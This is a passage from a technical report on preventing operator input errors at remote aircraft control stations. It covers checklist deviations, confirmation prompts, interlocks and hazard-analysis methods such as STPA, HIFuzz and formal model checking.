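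The problem came from having the software recommend decisions. People fell into a habit of following the voice, even when this led them to behave in new ways and take more risks. They did better overall, so following it was often sensible. But the habit would be dangerous in a supervisor whose job is to notice when the software is wrong. It resembles what Mosier and colleagues saw in crews who trusted a false warning.

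The study did not involve flying or test read-back, but it gives a reason to restrict a confirming voice to facts. The voice should read out the number the aircraft itself reports, as in "Target five hundred feet", and leave the comparison to the operator. If it said "Command confirmed" instead, an operator used to believing the voice would probably accept that judgment.

If the operator gives commands by speaking, the software needs to read back the value it is about to use and wait for the operator to agree, because it can mishear, just as a pilot can. Playing back a recording of the operator's words would sound reassuring but wouldn't show whether the software had understood them correctly.

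Spoken announcements also take up time on a channel that people need to talk to each other. In the Kansas City recordings, controllers and pilots occupied the frequency 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. A supervisor with ten aircraft, each announcing every new target, would soon have to talk over them or turn them down. Announcing only the targets that differ from the plan would keep the channel clear, but silence could then mean either that the target matches the plan or that the voice has failed. A small visual sign that the comparison has run would let the supervisor distinguish the two.

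## Why procedures are skipped and how they can be enforced

A procedure begins when somebody identifies a hazard and writes down an action that would prevent it or reveal it in time. Any procedure, including a read-back, works only if the operator knows it, has time for it, performs it and pays attention while doing so. The pilot at Nogales had no recorded training in switching consoles, was in a hurry and skipped the checklist for the switch.

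A procedure can fail often even when each of these conditions usually holds. If each holds 95% of the time when the ones before it do, the procedure works only 81% of the time.

Operators also tend to skip checks when they are most needed, because whatever makes an operator mistype a value can also make them skip the check. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 flights are hurried. Operators enter a wrong value on 10 of the hurried flights and 9 of the 900 calm ones, and they skip the check on 40% of hurried flights but only 1% of calm ones. About four of the 19 wrong values would then go unchecked, nearly all on hurried flights. Multiplying the 19 wrong values by the overall skip rate of 4.9% would give an estimate of only about one.

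### The NASA cockpit observations

The most detailed count of departures from procedure comes from *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010), a study of two-pilot airline crews. Berman, an airline pilot, sat behind the crew on 60 ordinary flights at three airlines and recorded every departure from the airline's written procedures that he could see, however small. The researchers called these "deviations" instead of errors because some were sensible, such as delaying a callout to listen to a controller.

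| Kind of deviation | Number | Average per flight | Caught and corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating the aircraft (setting switches, programming the automation, coordinating with others) | 314 | 5.2 | 111 (35%) |
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 28 (14%) |
| Monitoring the aircraft and the other pilot | 391 | 6.5 | 22 (6%) |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 161 (18%) |

Crews forgot a whole checklist only 13 times, and in 10 of those cases the other pilot suggested running it. Most of the deviations happened during checklists that crews did run.

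- In 48 cases, pilots skipped the first half of a two-part procedure. They were supposed to set the switches in a fixed sequence and then use the checklist to verify the important ones. Instead they set the switches as they read the list, so nothing verified the settings and any switch not on the list could be missed. Crews corrected one of the 48.
- In 43 cases, a pilot answered without looking, answered before looking, or gave a wrong answer. One captain replied "On" about an air supply that was off.
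- In 42 cases, pilots left out an item, did only part of it or worded the answer wrongly.
- In 31 cases, the checklist came at a bad time, such as when the aircraft was taxiing towards a runway intersection and both pilots should have been looking out.
- In 17 cases, a pilot recited the list from memory.

Many of these checklists would have sounded complete to a listener, so a control station log showing that the crew finished a checklist is weak evidence that anyone looked at the settings.

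The pilots' most common monitoring lapse was a missing or late "1,000 feet to go" call as the aircraft neared its assigned altitude. They missed it about a third of the time, often waiting for an automatic chime that sounds at the same point. The chime is reliable, but it won't sound if someone has set the automation incorrectly, which is when the call would be most useful. Pilots also left out 113 required verifications, and crews corrected only one omission.

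The researchers analysed the consequences of 518 deviations on 31 flights. Of these, 460 had no effect beyond weakening a safeguard, while 44 left the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or switch settings. More worryingly, nine approaches were still outside the airline's limits for speed, path or configuration at the height where the crew was required to abandon the landing, and eight of those crews landed anyway.

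The catch rate of 18% probably understates how many errors crews notice, because pilots may notice a trivial lapse and let it pass. Dismukes and Berman cite an earlier audit of airline flights in which crews caught 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which they caught 63%. Their own figures also come from one observer, who recorded more checklist and operating deviations in the aircraft he knew best. However, the crews knew he was watching, which probably made them more careful than usual.

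Pilots did nearly everything correctly but still averaged 3.2 checklist deviations per flight. At one airline, a flight involved 197 checklist challenges and responses, so that average is about 1.6 deviations per 100. The researchers put the deviation rate well below 1% of opportunities because they counted several ways to go wrong at each item.

### Interruption, habit and hurry

Dismukes and Berman inferred the causes from Berman's observations and earlier psychology research. They didn't interview the crews, and they call their explanations "somewhat speculative".

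Interruptions can cause skipped steps because finishing one familiar task is the cue to start the next. A pilot who stops to answer the radio loses that cue and may resume at a later step. Nowinski, Holbrook and Dismukes found 75 memory failures in a random sample of 1,299 incident reports. They sorted the reports into four themes, including missing cues and habitual actions replacing intended ones. A supervisor with several aircraft may face more interruptions than an airline crew, since any aircraft can need attention during another's checklist.

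Habit affects pilots' checklist replies as well as their actions. A pilot who has replied "set" hundreds of times may say it before looking, or may look at the switch and see the expected position instead of the real one. They may also remember setting it on a flight earlier the same day. In August 2005, a Helios Airways Boeing 737 left Cyprus with its pressurisation control in manual instead of automatic. The pilots missed this during their preflight procedures and again in two checklists. They then passed out from lack of oxygen, and all 121 people aboard died.

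The evidence on time pressure is mixed. The NTSB found that 55% of the flights in a set of crew-error accidents were running late, a far higher share than among ordinary flights. But the crews of the 15 late flights in the NASA study made no more deviations than the other crews. Lateness is a crude measure of hurry, because a crew may rush to leave on time.

Skipping a step also usually has no consequence, so pilots can get worse without realising it. Colleagues could tell them, but this is awkward, especially for a junior pilot. First officers pointed out 12.1% of the deviations that captains made while flying, whereas captains corrected 27.9% of those made by first officers. Crews on their first day together averaged 18.6 deviations a flight, compared with 13.9 for other crews. A control room that reshuffles its staff every shift might have the same problem.

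### Flight-control checks in business jets

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its gust lock on. The lock holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is parked. The jet ran off the runway and all seven people aboard died. The pilots could have found the lock by moving each control as far as it would go, which is a required check before take-off. Flight recorder data showed that they had skipped all or part of this check before 98% of the aircraft's previous 175 take-offs.

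NBAA's *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016) analysed recordings from 143,756 flights by 379 business aircraft between 2013 and 2015. Crews did no valid flight-control check on 2.03% of flights and only a partial check on 15.62%. Some of the partial checks may have been nearly complete, since a check counted as partial if even one control surface stopped short of full travel. But the rate of missed and partial checks across business aviation may well be higher, because only about 1% of operators had a programme to monitor their flight data, and those operators were probably more careful than most.

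The accident changed behaviour only slightly. The share of flights with no check fell from an average of 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards, though some of that fall may have preceded it, since the rate was 6.29% in January 2013. Missing and partial checks together made up 17.66% up to the final accident report and 17.58% in the three months after it. NBAA blamed complacency and a lack of discipline, which may be part of the cause. But if seven deaths and a public investigation barely changed the total, another reminder to be disciplined is unlikely to help much.

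### Ways to enforce a procedure

| Method | What it prevents | How people get round it | New hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and supervision | Skipping a step through ignorance or bad habits | They follow the procedure only while somebody is watching | Managers may retrain the crew and leave a bad control in place |
| A second person reading the checklist | Forgotten items | One person answers without looking and the other accepts it | Both people may look away from the aircraft at once |
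| Two-person authorisation | A dangerous command from one person alone | The second person approves out of habit, or the two share a password | Nobody can send the command if one person is missing |
| Electronic checklist that senses the aircraft's state | Lost places and wrong answers about items it can sense | They tick off items it can't sense | A faulty sensor may mark an item as done |
| Interlock | The action itself, until a condition is met | They use an override or disable the sensor | It may block an urgent command |

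**Training** works better when people find out what they missed. Dismukes and Berman suggest that an instructor secretly ask one pilot to make a mistake, to see whether the other catches it. Instructors can also add simulator faults that pilots would find by running the checklist carefully. Ordinary check flights find fewer problems with checklists and monitoring than observation studies do, and check flights teach pilots which rules the airline really cares about. A control station can record every command and screen, so supervisors could review routine flights as well as announced tests.

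The second person on a checklist needs an answer that shows what the first person looked at. At one airline, the reply to "Hydraulics" was "Checked and On", meant to cover gauges on one panel and switches on another, but some pilots looked only at the switches. Dismukes and Berman propose "Gauges checked and switches on". At a control station, "Target altitude, five thousand" is a better answer than "Altitude set". Splitting an item into parts also makes the pilot address each part, but it lengthens the list, which makes people more likely to lose their place.

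In **two-person authorisation**, one operator prepares a command, which then appears on a second operator's screen with the aircraft's name and the value the software will use. The station won't send the command until the second operator approves it, whereas skipping a checklist doesn't stop a command from being sent. This method suits commands that are rarely urgent and can destroy an aircraft, such as erasing its onboard memory.

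When a second person must approve each command, they can do so without checking it, and they add little if they trust the first operator. A stronger safeguard is to have both people enter the value separately and have the software compare the entries. If each independently mistypes one value in 100, both will be wrong once in 10,000 commands, and the comparison will miss only the rare cases where they make the same mistake. It doesn't help if both misheard the controller. Entering the value twice also takes time, so a single person should be able to order an aircraft to stop, hold or turn away.

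**Electronic checklists** on some airliners sense the position of many controls, so after setting the switches, the pilots go straight to the unfinished items. One manufacturer shows these in white and completed items in green. Dismukes and Berman describe a further generation that would warn the crew if they entered the next phase of flight with a checklist unfinished, and would move a postponed item to a later checklist. Only one of their 60 flights used an electronic checklist, so they couldn't measure the benefit. They also warn that pilots may rely on the checklist and become careless about setting the switches.

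On a remote aircraft, such a checklist needs time-stamped reports from the aircraft itself. Without them, an item may show green based on the aircraft's state before the link failed.

Interlocks don't depend on anyone's attention, but someone has to choose the right condition and build a device that enforces it. The Gulfstream at Bedford had an interlock meant to restrict the thrust levers while the gust lock was on. The NTSB found that it let the levers move much further than intended and listed this as a contributing factor in the accident. The pilots therefore got enough thrust to accelerate down the runway with the controls locked.

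An interlock can also block the right action, as the Boeing 777's disabled go-around switches did on Emirates flight 521. In September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw, right wheels first. To prevent reverse thrust from deploying in flight, the software blocked it until both main legs carried weight. The left leg touched down about nine seconds after the right, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway, killing two people. The interlock guarded against a real danger, but the designers had chosen a condition that an actual landing could fail to meet.

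An override solves part of this problem. Using it should require a deliberate extra action, and the station should first show the operator which condition blocked the command. If operators use the override every day, the condition is probably wrong. The interlock should also run on the aircraft where possible, because a control station on a slow link may be checking the condition against old data.

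### Why "Are you sure?" stops working

A confirmation prompt is the easiest barrier to add to a control station, and one of the weakest. Suppose an operator sends 1,000 commands, 5 of them wrong, and the station displays "Are you sure?" each time. "Yes" is the right answer 995 times, so the operator learns to press it without reading the prompt. The prompt also appears when the operator feels most certain. Someone who typed 500 instead of 5,000 can answer "Yes" without checking the number, because they only have to confirm that they want to change the altitude, and they are sure of that.

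Habituation is the weakening of a response to something repeated. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at computer security warnings. Activity in the areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with each repeat. The scans measure how the brain responds to a picture, so they don't show that people made worse decisions.

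In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) report a three-week field experiment on how people responded to permission warnings on mobile devices. People heeded the warnings substantially less over time. When the warnings' appearance kept changing, compliance fell much more slowly and was still high at the end.

A control station could vary its prompts in the same way, but operators would lose the benefit of a familiar layout, and they could still notice a box without checking the number in it. Prompting less often is probably better. If the station prompts only for the 20 most unusual commands, and 2 of those are wrong, one prompt in ten is useful instead of one in 200. The other 3 wrong commands get no prompt, so they need a different safeguard.

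### Making the operator restate the value

Hospitals have tested a stronger prompt in a randomised trial. A doctor ordering a drug on a computer can have the wrong patient's record open, much as a supervisor can have the wrong aircraft selected. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, assigned 4,028 staff to three groups and analysed 901,776 ordering sessions. One group had no prompt. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, the second saw the patient's name, gender and age and had to click once to continue. The third had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen opened.

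| Prompt | Change in the odds of a wrong-patient order | Wrong orders per 100,000, starting from 58 |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58 |
| One click | 16% lower | 49 |
| Retyping the patient's details | 40% lower | 35 |

The last column applies the trial's results to the rate the researchers had estimated for 2009. Retyping was clearly better than clicking, but it still left more than half of the wrong orders.

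The trial counted orders that somebody cancelled and soon placed again for a different patient. The researchers checked 223 such cases and found that 170 were wrong-patient orders. This method misses errors that nobody noticed, which are the most dangerous, so the effect of retyping on them is unknown.

To confirm an altitude, the operator would type it again with the first entry hidden. An operator who typed 500 by accident will probably type 5000 the second time, and the software can block the command until the two entries match. If the first entry stays on the screen, the operator can copy the mistake. Copying a one-time code, as Ramos Silva and Burke's language models did, is even worse because it requires no thought about the command. Retyping the aircraft's name is the closest match to the hospital trial. Retyping the altitude or the name doesn't help an operator who has the wrong altitude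 or the wrong aircraft in mind.

Retyping also takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it added 6.2 seconds to each session at first, and 4.0 seconds for staff who knew the system better. At 6 seconds each, 40 commands would take a supervisor four extra minutes per flight. The faster times could reflect skill, or staff may have begun to retype the details without thinking.

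Some remedies take no extra time. Newborns often share a temporary name such as "Babygirl", so one intensive care unit added the mother's first name, as in "Wendysgirl". Columbia University reported that the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36%. In *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, wrong-patient orders were less common when the screen showed the patient's photograph. Neither study assigned patients at random, so the evidence is weaker than the trial's. But giving aircraft dissimilar call signs takes almost no effort, and a picture or colour for each one would be easy to add.

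### The order of preference in MIL-STD-882E

The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), ranks protective measures from most to least effective. The table applies the standard's five levels to an operator who types 500 instead of 5,000 while the aircraft is at 3,000 feet.

| Level | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eliminate the hazard through design | The station loads the assigned altitude as data, so nobody types it | The data may be wrong |
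| 2. Alter the design to reduce the risk | A knob that moves in hundreds of feet replaces the keypad | The operator may stop at the wrong number, though probably a nearby one |
| 3. Add an engineered feature or device | Software refuses any altitude too close to the ground ahead | 500 feet is high enough over a coastal plain |
| 4. Provide a warning | The display shows "descend 2,500 ft" in amber | The operator may not read it |
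| 5. Use signs, procedures, training or protective equipment | The operator reads the typed digits aloud | The operator may skip this or say the number they expected |

Under the standard, programmes should avoid relying on the fifth level alone when an accident could be "Catastrophic" or "Critical". A death or a loss of at least $10 million is catastrophic, and a loss of $1 million to $10 million is critical. The Syracuse crash, which cost about $6.1 million and hurt nobody, would count as critical. A programme may record a hazard as eliminated only if the accident can no longer happen, so training and warnings do not qualify.

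These rules leave room for judgement. They use "should", which is weaker than "shall", and a programme has to reduce risk only within the limits of cost, schedule and performance. The first two levels are expensive once a design has been built, as the XQ-58A team found. The order of the levels is a sound default, but it has exceptions. The hospital trial fits it, since the prompt that blocked the order screen did better than the one people could click past. A badly chosen interlock, however, can be worse than a good warning, as the Warsaw landing showed.

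US military programmes still follow this version of the standard. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a supplement to Air Force safety rules, refers to it. However, slides published by NDIA (2024), a defence industry association, list 62 gaps that reviewers had found in the standard and describe plans for a possible successor.

### The case for procedures

A crew can adopt a procedure before its next flight, whereas a design change may take years to reach every aircraft. More than half of the Airbus aircraft exposed to the position-entry error still lacked the upgrade three years after it became available. During the NASA study, one airline fixed an approach checklist that had forced crews to stop halfway until it was time to tell the cabin crew to sit down. If a control station turns out to have a dangerous field, the right response the same day is a spoken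 check of that field.

Procedures can also cover hazards that no designer foresaw, whereas an interlock acts only on conditions that somebody anticipated and a sensor can measure. On one flight that Dismukes and Berman describe, a ground controller gave another aircraft an instruction that would have brought the two aircraft face to face on the taxiway. Pilots have a general duty to monitor and speak up, so the first officer was listening and challenged the controller at once, which prevented the conflict.

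Procedures are easy to add, which is also a weakness, because each new hazard can add a line to the checklist and every line takes time and attention from the rest. A programme that adopts a spoken check as a stopgap should set a date for the design change that will replace it.

Frequent deviations can show which procedures need changing. At one of the airlines in the NASA study, crews were supposed to set the switches during descent and then verify them with a checklist, but most crews used the checklist to set them. Dismukes and Berman suspected that the procedure didn't suit the conditions of a real descent. If most operators at a control station skip the same check, watching them work will probably achieve more than ordering them to comply.

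## Finding interface hazards before flight

Before a control station is in use, engineers can find many faulty fields and missing messages by analysing the design on paper, checking a model of it with software, or acting out operators' errors in simulated flights. Watching operators skip a check can also reveal a bad procedure, but only once the station is in use.

Older safety methods are poorly suited to finding interface hazards because they look for parts that break. When a pilot types four digits into a field that keeps three, the keyboard, radio and autopilot all work as designed. In the 2019 thesis *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming*, Robertson argues that earlier analyses of autonomous drones calculated the chance of a component failing, which is different from preventing a hazard. STPA, the method used to find the gap in the XQ-58A's display, also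 covers interactions between working parts.

### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the method into four steps.

1. List the losses to prevent, such as a death or a wrecked aircraft, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as an aircraft too close to the ground.
2. Draw a diagram of who or what commands what. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up it.
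3. Take each command and work out when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.
4. Write scenarios that explain how each unsafe command could come about.

Many scenarios begin with false feedback. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold for landing. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air, and the lander crashes. A misleading display can lead an operator to make the same error.

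Newcomers tend to get stuck on the fourth step of STPA. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for scenarios to guide newcomers and help reviewers find gaps.

### A worked example: "set altitude"

Suppose a cargo aircraft is flying at 3,000 feet and 160 knots towards a 4,000-foot ridge 15 kilometres away. Another aircraft is overhead at 7,000 feet. A controller clears the cargo aircraft to climb to 5,000 feet.

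The altitude field at the control station takes three digits, in hundreds of feet, and drops any digits after the third without warning. The target box beside it repeats whatever the field holds. The station shows the aircraft's measured altitude but no acknowledgement.

The losses are deaths and a destroyed aircraft. The hazard is that the aircraft comes too close to the ground or to other traffic. The diagram looks like this:

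```
Air traffic controller
   | clearance, by voice        ^ read-back, by voice
   v                            |
Remote pilot
   | digits, "send"             ^ target box, measured altitude
   v                            |
Control station
   | "set altitude", by radio   ^ measured altitude only
   v                            |
Autopilot
   | climb or descend           ^ altitude from sensors
   v                            |
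Aircraft
```

The station needs its own box in the diagram because it can change the number the operator enters before passing it to the aircraft. The next step is to find the unsafe versions of the command.

| Kind of unsafe command | Example for "set altitude" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The pilot sends no further command while the aircraft is still at 3,000 feet and approaching the ridge |
| Given | The station sends an altitude above 7,000 feet while the other aircraft is overhead |
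| Wrong time or order | The pilot sends the climb before the controller has cleared it |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Doesn't apply to a single message, but would apply to an "up" key that the pilot holds down |

In one scenario, the station could send too high an altitude because the pilot, who has come from a station where altitudes are in feet, types 5000. The field keeps 500, which means 50,000 feet. The aircraft climbs at 1,000 feet per minute, as the pilot expects, for two minutes. It then passes 5,000 feet and two minutes later reaches the other aircraft's altitude. Limiting the target to the aircraft's ceiling, say 25,000 feet, would not change this four-minute climb.

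The design must therefore require the field to refuse any entry that does not have exactly three digits, keep the old target in force and display the reason. Engineers can trace this requirement back through the scenario to the unsafe command and the hazard, so anyone who later wants to remove it can see what it prevents. It would not stop a pilot who thinks in feet and wants 500 feet from typing 500 and ordering 50,000 feet, so the team would have to repeat the analysis and add the unit to the display.

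In a second scenario, the pilot correctly types 050, but the radio link loses the message. The target box shows 050 anyway, so the pilot assumes the climb is about to start, turns to other work and sends nothing more as the ridge approaches. The aircraft will reach the ridge in about three minutes. It needs a minute and a half of climbing to clear the ridge by 500 feet, so the pilot has about a minute and a half to notice that the climb hasn't started.

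The best remedy is an acknowledgement from the aircraft. If the design is already fixed, the team can instead write a procedure in which the operator sends an altitude, watches the measured altitude until it moves the right way, and sends the command again if it hasn't moved within 20 seconds. Repeating "set altitude" is harmless. But the procedure would not catch the digit fault, because the aircraft does start to climb in that scenario.

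### Have Leash: the planned wingman flight

Hobbs and colleagues applied STPA to Have Leash, the planned formation flight with a safety filter on the neural network's commands, before anybody had built the system. Most of the analysis concerns signals between computers, but several of its requirements deal with what people type and see.

The analysis showed that the crew would have to enter new boundaries for the permitted airspace during the flight, as conditions on the test range changed. A boundary drawn too close to the aircraft might leave the filter unable to keep the aircraft from crossing it. The team debated whether the filter or the crew's interface should check for this, and chose the interface so that the crew would see the problem before the values went to the filter. The team also recorded the previously unstated assumption that the crew would change the boundary only while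 the safety pilot was flying.

Other requirements are that the units and format for the boundary and the safe distance between aircraft be "reasonably obvious to the operator", and that software check that the values are reasonable. After the crew switches the filter off in flight, the interface has to warn them before they switch it back on if the aircraft is too close to the other one or outside the boundary. The analysis also considers a false report of whether the protection system is engaged, which could lead the safety pilot to take over needlessly and spoil the test, or to fail to take over when the aircraft needs a pilot.

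Some of these requirements are too vague to test. A designer can't tell from "reasonably obvious" whether to print "ft" beside the box, and the remedy for a false status is only that the system shall report the correct one. The diagram may be part of the reason, since the team left the interface out of it to keep it simple. Without the interface in the diagram, the method doesn't prompt anyone to ask how the interface might alter a number.

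The analysis offers a safeguard of each type in case a person selects the wrong formation position. The aircraft must not fly to a position that breaks a safety limit, and the person sending the position must double-check it, for example as a checklist item. The first safeguard stops dangerous positions even if the person skips the check, but it doesn't stop a wrong position that is within the safety limits.

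Hobbs and colleagues describe the tables as work in progress from a "multi-year effort" and give no count of hours.

### The Dutch scale model

McCafferty and Bumgardner applied STPA to a real aircraft, the scale model of an A320, which by then had six electric propellers in place of its jets. The team derived 73 unsafe control actions from 33 control actions.

One finding closely matches the XQ-58A's display gap. A light at the control station showed that the model's guidance software was healthy and should be able to take control, but not whether it had done so. If the software didn't take control when the operator handed it over, or took it and then failed, the operator might leave the stick alone while nothing was steering the aircraft properly. The team added a tone that sounded whenever control dropped back to the operator, a second person to watch the mode, and a rule that the operator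 should expect every handover to fail. The rule is sensible, but to follow it the operator has to distrust a light that is nearly always followed by a successful handover.

The team banned seat swaps at the station during flight because somebody might knock the autopilot switch, or move the throttle while the software was flying. Nothing on the throttle or the displays showed the lever's new position, so the aircraft could surge or lose power when the operator switched the autopilot off.

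Most of the remedies were procedures because the design was already fixed, but the team could still ask for small display changes. Drawing the diagram was useful in itself. Every team member insisted that a roll command didn't move the flaps, but according to the documentation it did. The engineer who wrote the software then explained that the command was still in the code but switched off.

McCafferty and Bumgardner estimate that they needed 10 to 15 hours of reading and tutorials to become comfortable with the method. They don't give a total time for the analysis, but say it took significantly longer than a traditional test hazard analysis. They also found it hard to identify specific hardware and software failures with the method, and could not use it to determine whether they had chosen the right batteries.

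STPA deliberately leaves out probabilities. McCafferty and Bumgardner consider this a benefit because it stopped people from dismissing a case with "the operator would never do that" and made them look for circumstances in which the operator might. The drawback is that STPA did not rank the 73 unsafe actions by importance.

The team also removed cases that needed several things to go wrong together, which kept the list manageable. But a frozen console, a skipped checklist and a lever in the wrong position combined to cause the Nogales crash, so a programme that leaves such cases off its list has to cover them another way.

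### Evidence that STPA finds more

Neither study counted the hazards that STPA found and a traditional analysis had missed. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) comes closer to such a count. Experts from the FAA, NASA, the European and Brazilian regulators and the UN's aviation agency learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had already been through standard safety assessments. They found flaws that independent teams had overlooked, and all respondents said that STPA was better at bringing out assumptions about human behaviour.

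Opinions gathered at the end of a course are weak evidence, and Thomas co-wrote the method's handbook. An engine-control case in the same report is more persuasive. Engineers applied STPA to a system that had passed its reviews and flown for two years, and found 30 further causes of unsafe behaviour. Similar systems on other aircraft, developed without STPA, later shut down both engines in two separate events. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, these events matched the earlier predictions, including pilot actions that the safety assessment had assumed wouldn't happen.

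Thomas and Van Houdt write that a project should have a qualified facilitator, usually someone with years of experience on large STPA projects. A small drone company may find such a person harder to get than 15 hours of study time.

### HIFuzz: injecting human errors

An analysis on paper can suggest that a throttle in the wrong position is dangerous, but someone has to fly the software to see what the aircraft does. In spring 2023 a research drone crossed its programmed boundary, left its route and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400 feet. The remote pilot had not set what the drone should do at the boundary and had left the throttle slightly above neutral.

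*HIFuzz* (Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues, 2024) presents a test system that looks for such combinations. It adapts fuzz testing, in which software feeds a program many varied inputs to see which ones cause trouble. Here the inputs are human actions at different moments in a flight, such as moving the throttle, changing mode or cutting the motors.

| Level | Who acts | Where the drone flies | Tests run |
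|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Software imitating the pilot | Simulator | 700 |
| 2 | A person with a real hand controller | Simulator | 29 |
| 3 | A person with a real hand controller | Outdoors | 1 |

The researchers started from two known incidents and defined about 160,000 combinations of action, mode, throttle position, wind and boundary settings. They ran 700 of these automatically, grouped the results by similarity and picked 29 for people to repeat, which took about an hour. At the second level, a phone app told the tester what to do and when. The researchers initially disagreed about 12 of the 29 results, but after discussion they judged 19 problematic.

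They sorted the problems into eight types.

| Vulnerability | What can happen |
|---|---|
| Control sticks in the wrong position | The drone climbs, drops or leaves its course when the person takes over |
| Automatic safety responses not set up | Drones in the same fleet react differently to the same problem |
| Autopilot ignores human input | The person and the software fight for control |
| Unsuitable mode available on a switch | In one mode, the drone stops responding to the hand controller |
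| Drone changes mode without notice | The person doesn't understand what it is doing |
| Person changes mode at a bad moment | In one test, the drone kept climbing and reached 377 metres |
| Person doesn't fly as the mode requires | The person lacks the skills for that mode or fails to use them |
| Person loses track of events | A complex series of events leaves the person unable to recover |

In three tests, the pilot pressed the switch that cuts the motors. One drone landed at once, as intended, and another flew home. In the third test, the autopilot didn't detect that the pilot had intervened, and the drone crashed after what Chambers and colleagues call a "tug-of-war". The researchers hadn't seen this kind of conflict before. They compare it to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots pulled it up.

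The known cause of the throttle problem was that the flight controller would start the motors only with the throttle fully down, but a pilot who took over in flight with the throttle down would send the drone into the ground. Pilots therefore had to move the throttle to neutral during every take-off, in case they had to take over later.

Field tests showed that pilots nearly always remembered to set the throttle lever. They set it slightly wrong because they were watching several drones take off at once. A reminder, though the simplest fix, would have given them one more thing to attend to. The researchers instead reprogrammed the take-off so that the throttle could start in neutral, which removed the task. They also added a warning for a throttle left out of position. The one field test they had completed confirmed that a fix worked, apparently this one.

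HIFuzz doesn't show how often people make these errors, because the app tells the testers to make them. The testers were also members of the research team, testing their own system. A simulator can also miss faults. For several months, the same drones had a take-off fault that appeared in about one in seven real take-offs but never in simulation.

### Checking every path through a model

Seven hundred tests cover fewer than one in 200 of the combinations that Chambers and colleagues defined. Formal checking can cover all of them, but only for a simplified model of the interface. An engineer describes the interface as a set of states and the events that lead from one state to another, then writes a rule that must always hold. A program called a model checker follows every possible path through these states. If any path breaks the rule, the program returns that path as a counterexample.

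A small model can describe the station in the worked example. In each state below, the left number is the target the aircraft holds and the right number is the target the display shows.

```
Ready: 3,000 | 3,000
   |
   | pilot presses "send"
   v
In transit: 3,000 | 5,000
   |
   |-- message arrives --> Agreed: 5,000 | 5,000
   |
   |-- message lost -----> Wrong:  3,000 | 5,000
```

The two numbers must match whenever no message is in transit. The checker finds a sequence of events that breaks this rule, in which the operator presses "send" and the message is lost.

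Suppose the designer changes the display so that it keeps the old target until the aircraft reports the new one, and shows "no reply" if no report arrives in time. The checker finds another way for the numbers to differ. The aircraft receives the message and changes its target to 5,000, but its report is lost, so the display still shows 3,000. The station cannot distinguish this from a lost command, so the designer has to relax the rule to allow a mismatch when the display shows "no reply". The new design satisfies the relaxed rule. A person might have spotted both faults in a model this small, but the checker is just as thorough with thousands of states.

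Models grow quickly. The diagram has four states, so a station with ten aircraft, each with one such command, has about a million combinations. Computers can handle that, but adding modes, timers and several operators multiplies the number. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, note that models of people's tasks reach the limit of what computers can handle sooner than models of the interface alone.

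Some of the reviewed work compares a model of what the machine does with a model of what the operator thinks it does. Any path on which the two models disagree is a possible mode confusion. The hard part is making the operator model accurate, and one proposal is to build it from questionnaires and then refine it.

A model can include the words "no reply", but it can't show whether a busy pilot will look at them. The "IDLE" label that both pilots missed on Emirates flight 521 was correct, so it would have passed a check that the label matched the mode. Researchers usually study attention with simulations instead. One such model estimates where a pilot will look from how noticeable each part of the display is, how much effort it takes to look at it, and what the pilot expects and values. Simulations don't cover every case, and Wang and Pinto describe formal models of workload as relatively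 unexplored.

### Tracing bad advice from software

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) describes a newer method for software that recommends actions to a person. Analysts draw the person and the software as two parallel loops of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting, and mark each point where information crosses between the loops. They match each point against a general list of failures, adapt those failures to the system, and trace each one back to its causes and forward to its effects.

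One question on the list is whether the software's answer changes a lot when its input changes a little. In an invented example, software suggests a landing order to air traffic controllers but keeps revising it. Controllers may stop reading the suggestions, or start accepting them without understanding them. One way to stop the repeated revisions is to make the software keep its answer until the input has changed by a clear margin.

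Larwood and colleagues don't report how many hours the method takes or any test on a real system, so its value is unproven. The method would suit a station that proposes altitudes, since a proposal that switches between 5,000 and 6,000 feet while the pilot is reading it can cause errors. It probably wouldn't find a field that drops digits, and its developers don't intend it to replace ordinary interface or safety analysis.

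### Choosing a method

No published study appears to have applied all of these methods to the same control station, so the comparison below draws on separate projects with different aims.

| Method | Best at finding | Likely to miss | Reported effort | Earliest use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Missing feedback, and commands that are unsafe in context | How often an error happens | 10 to 15 hours to learn; 11 working days for the XQ-58A, plus training | Before a design exists |
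| Tracing method (Larwood and colleagues) | Effects of unstable or unclear advice | Typing slips | Not reported | Early design |
| Formal checking | Every path that breaks a stated rule | Inattention, and anything left out of the model | Depends on the size of the model | Once the interface's rules are written down |
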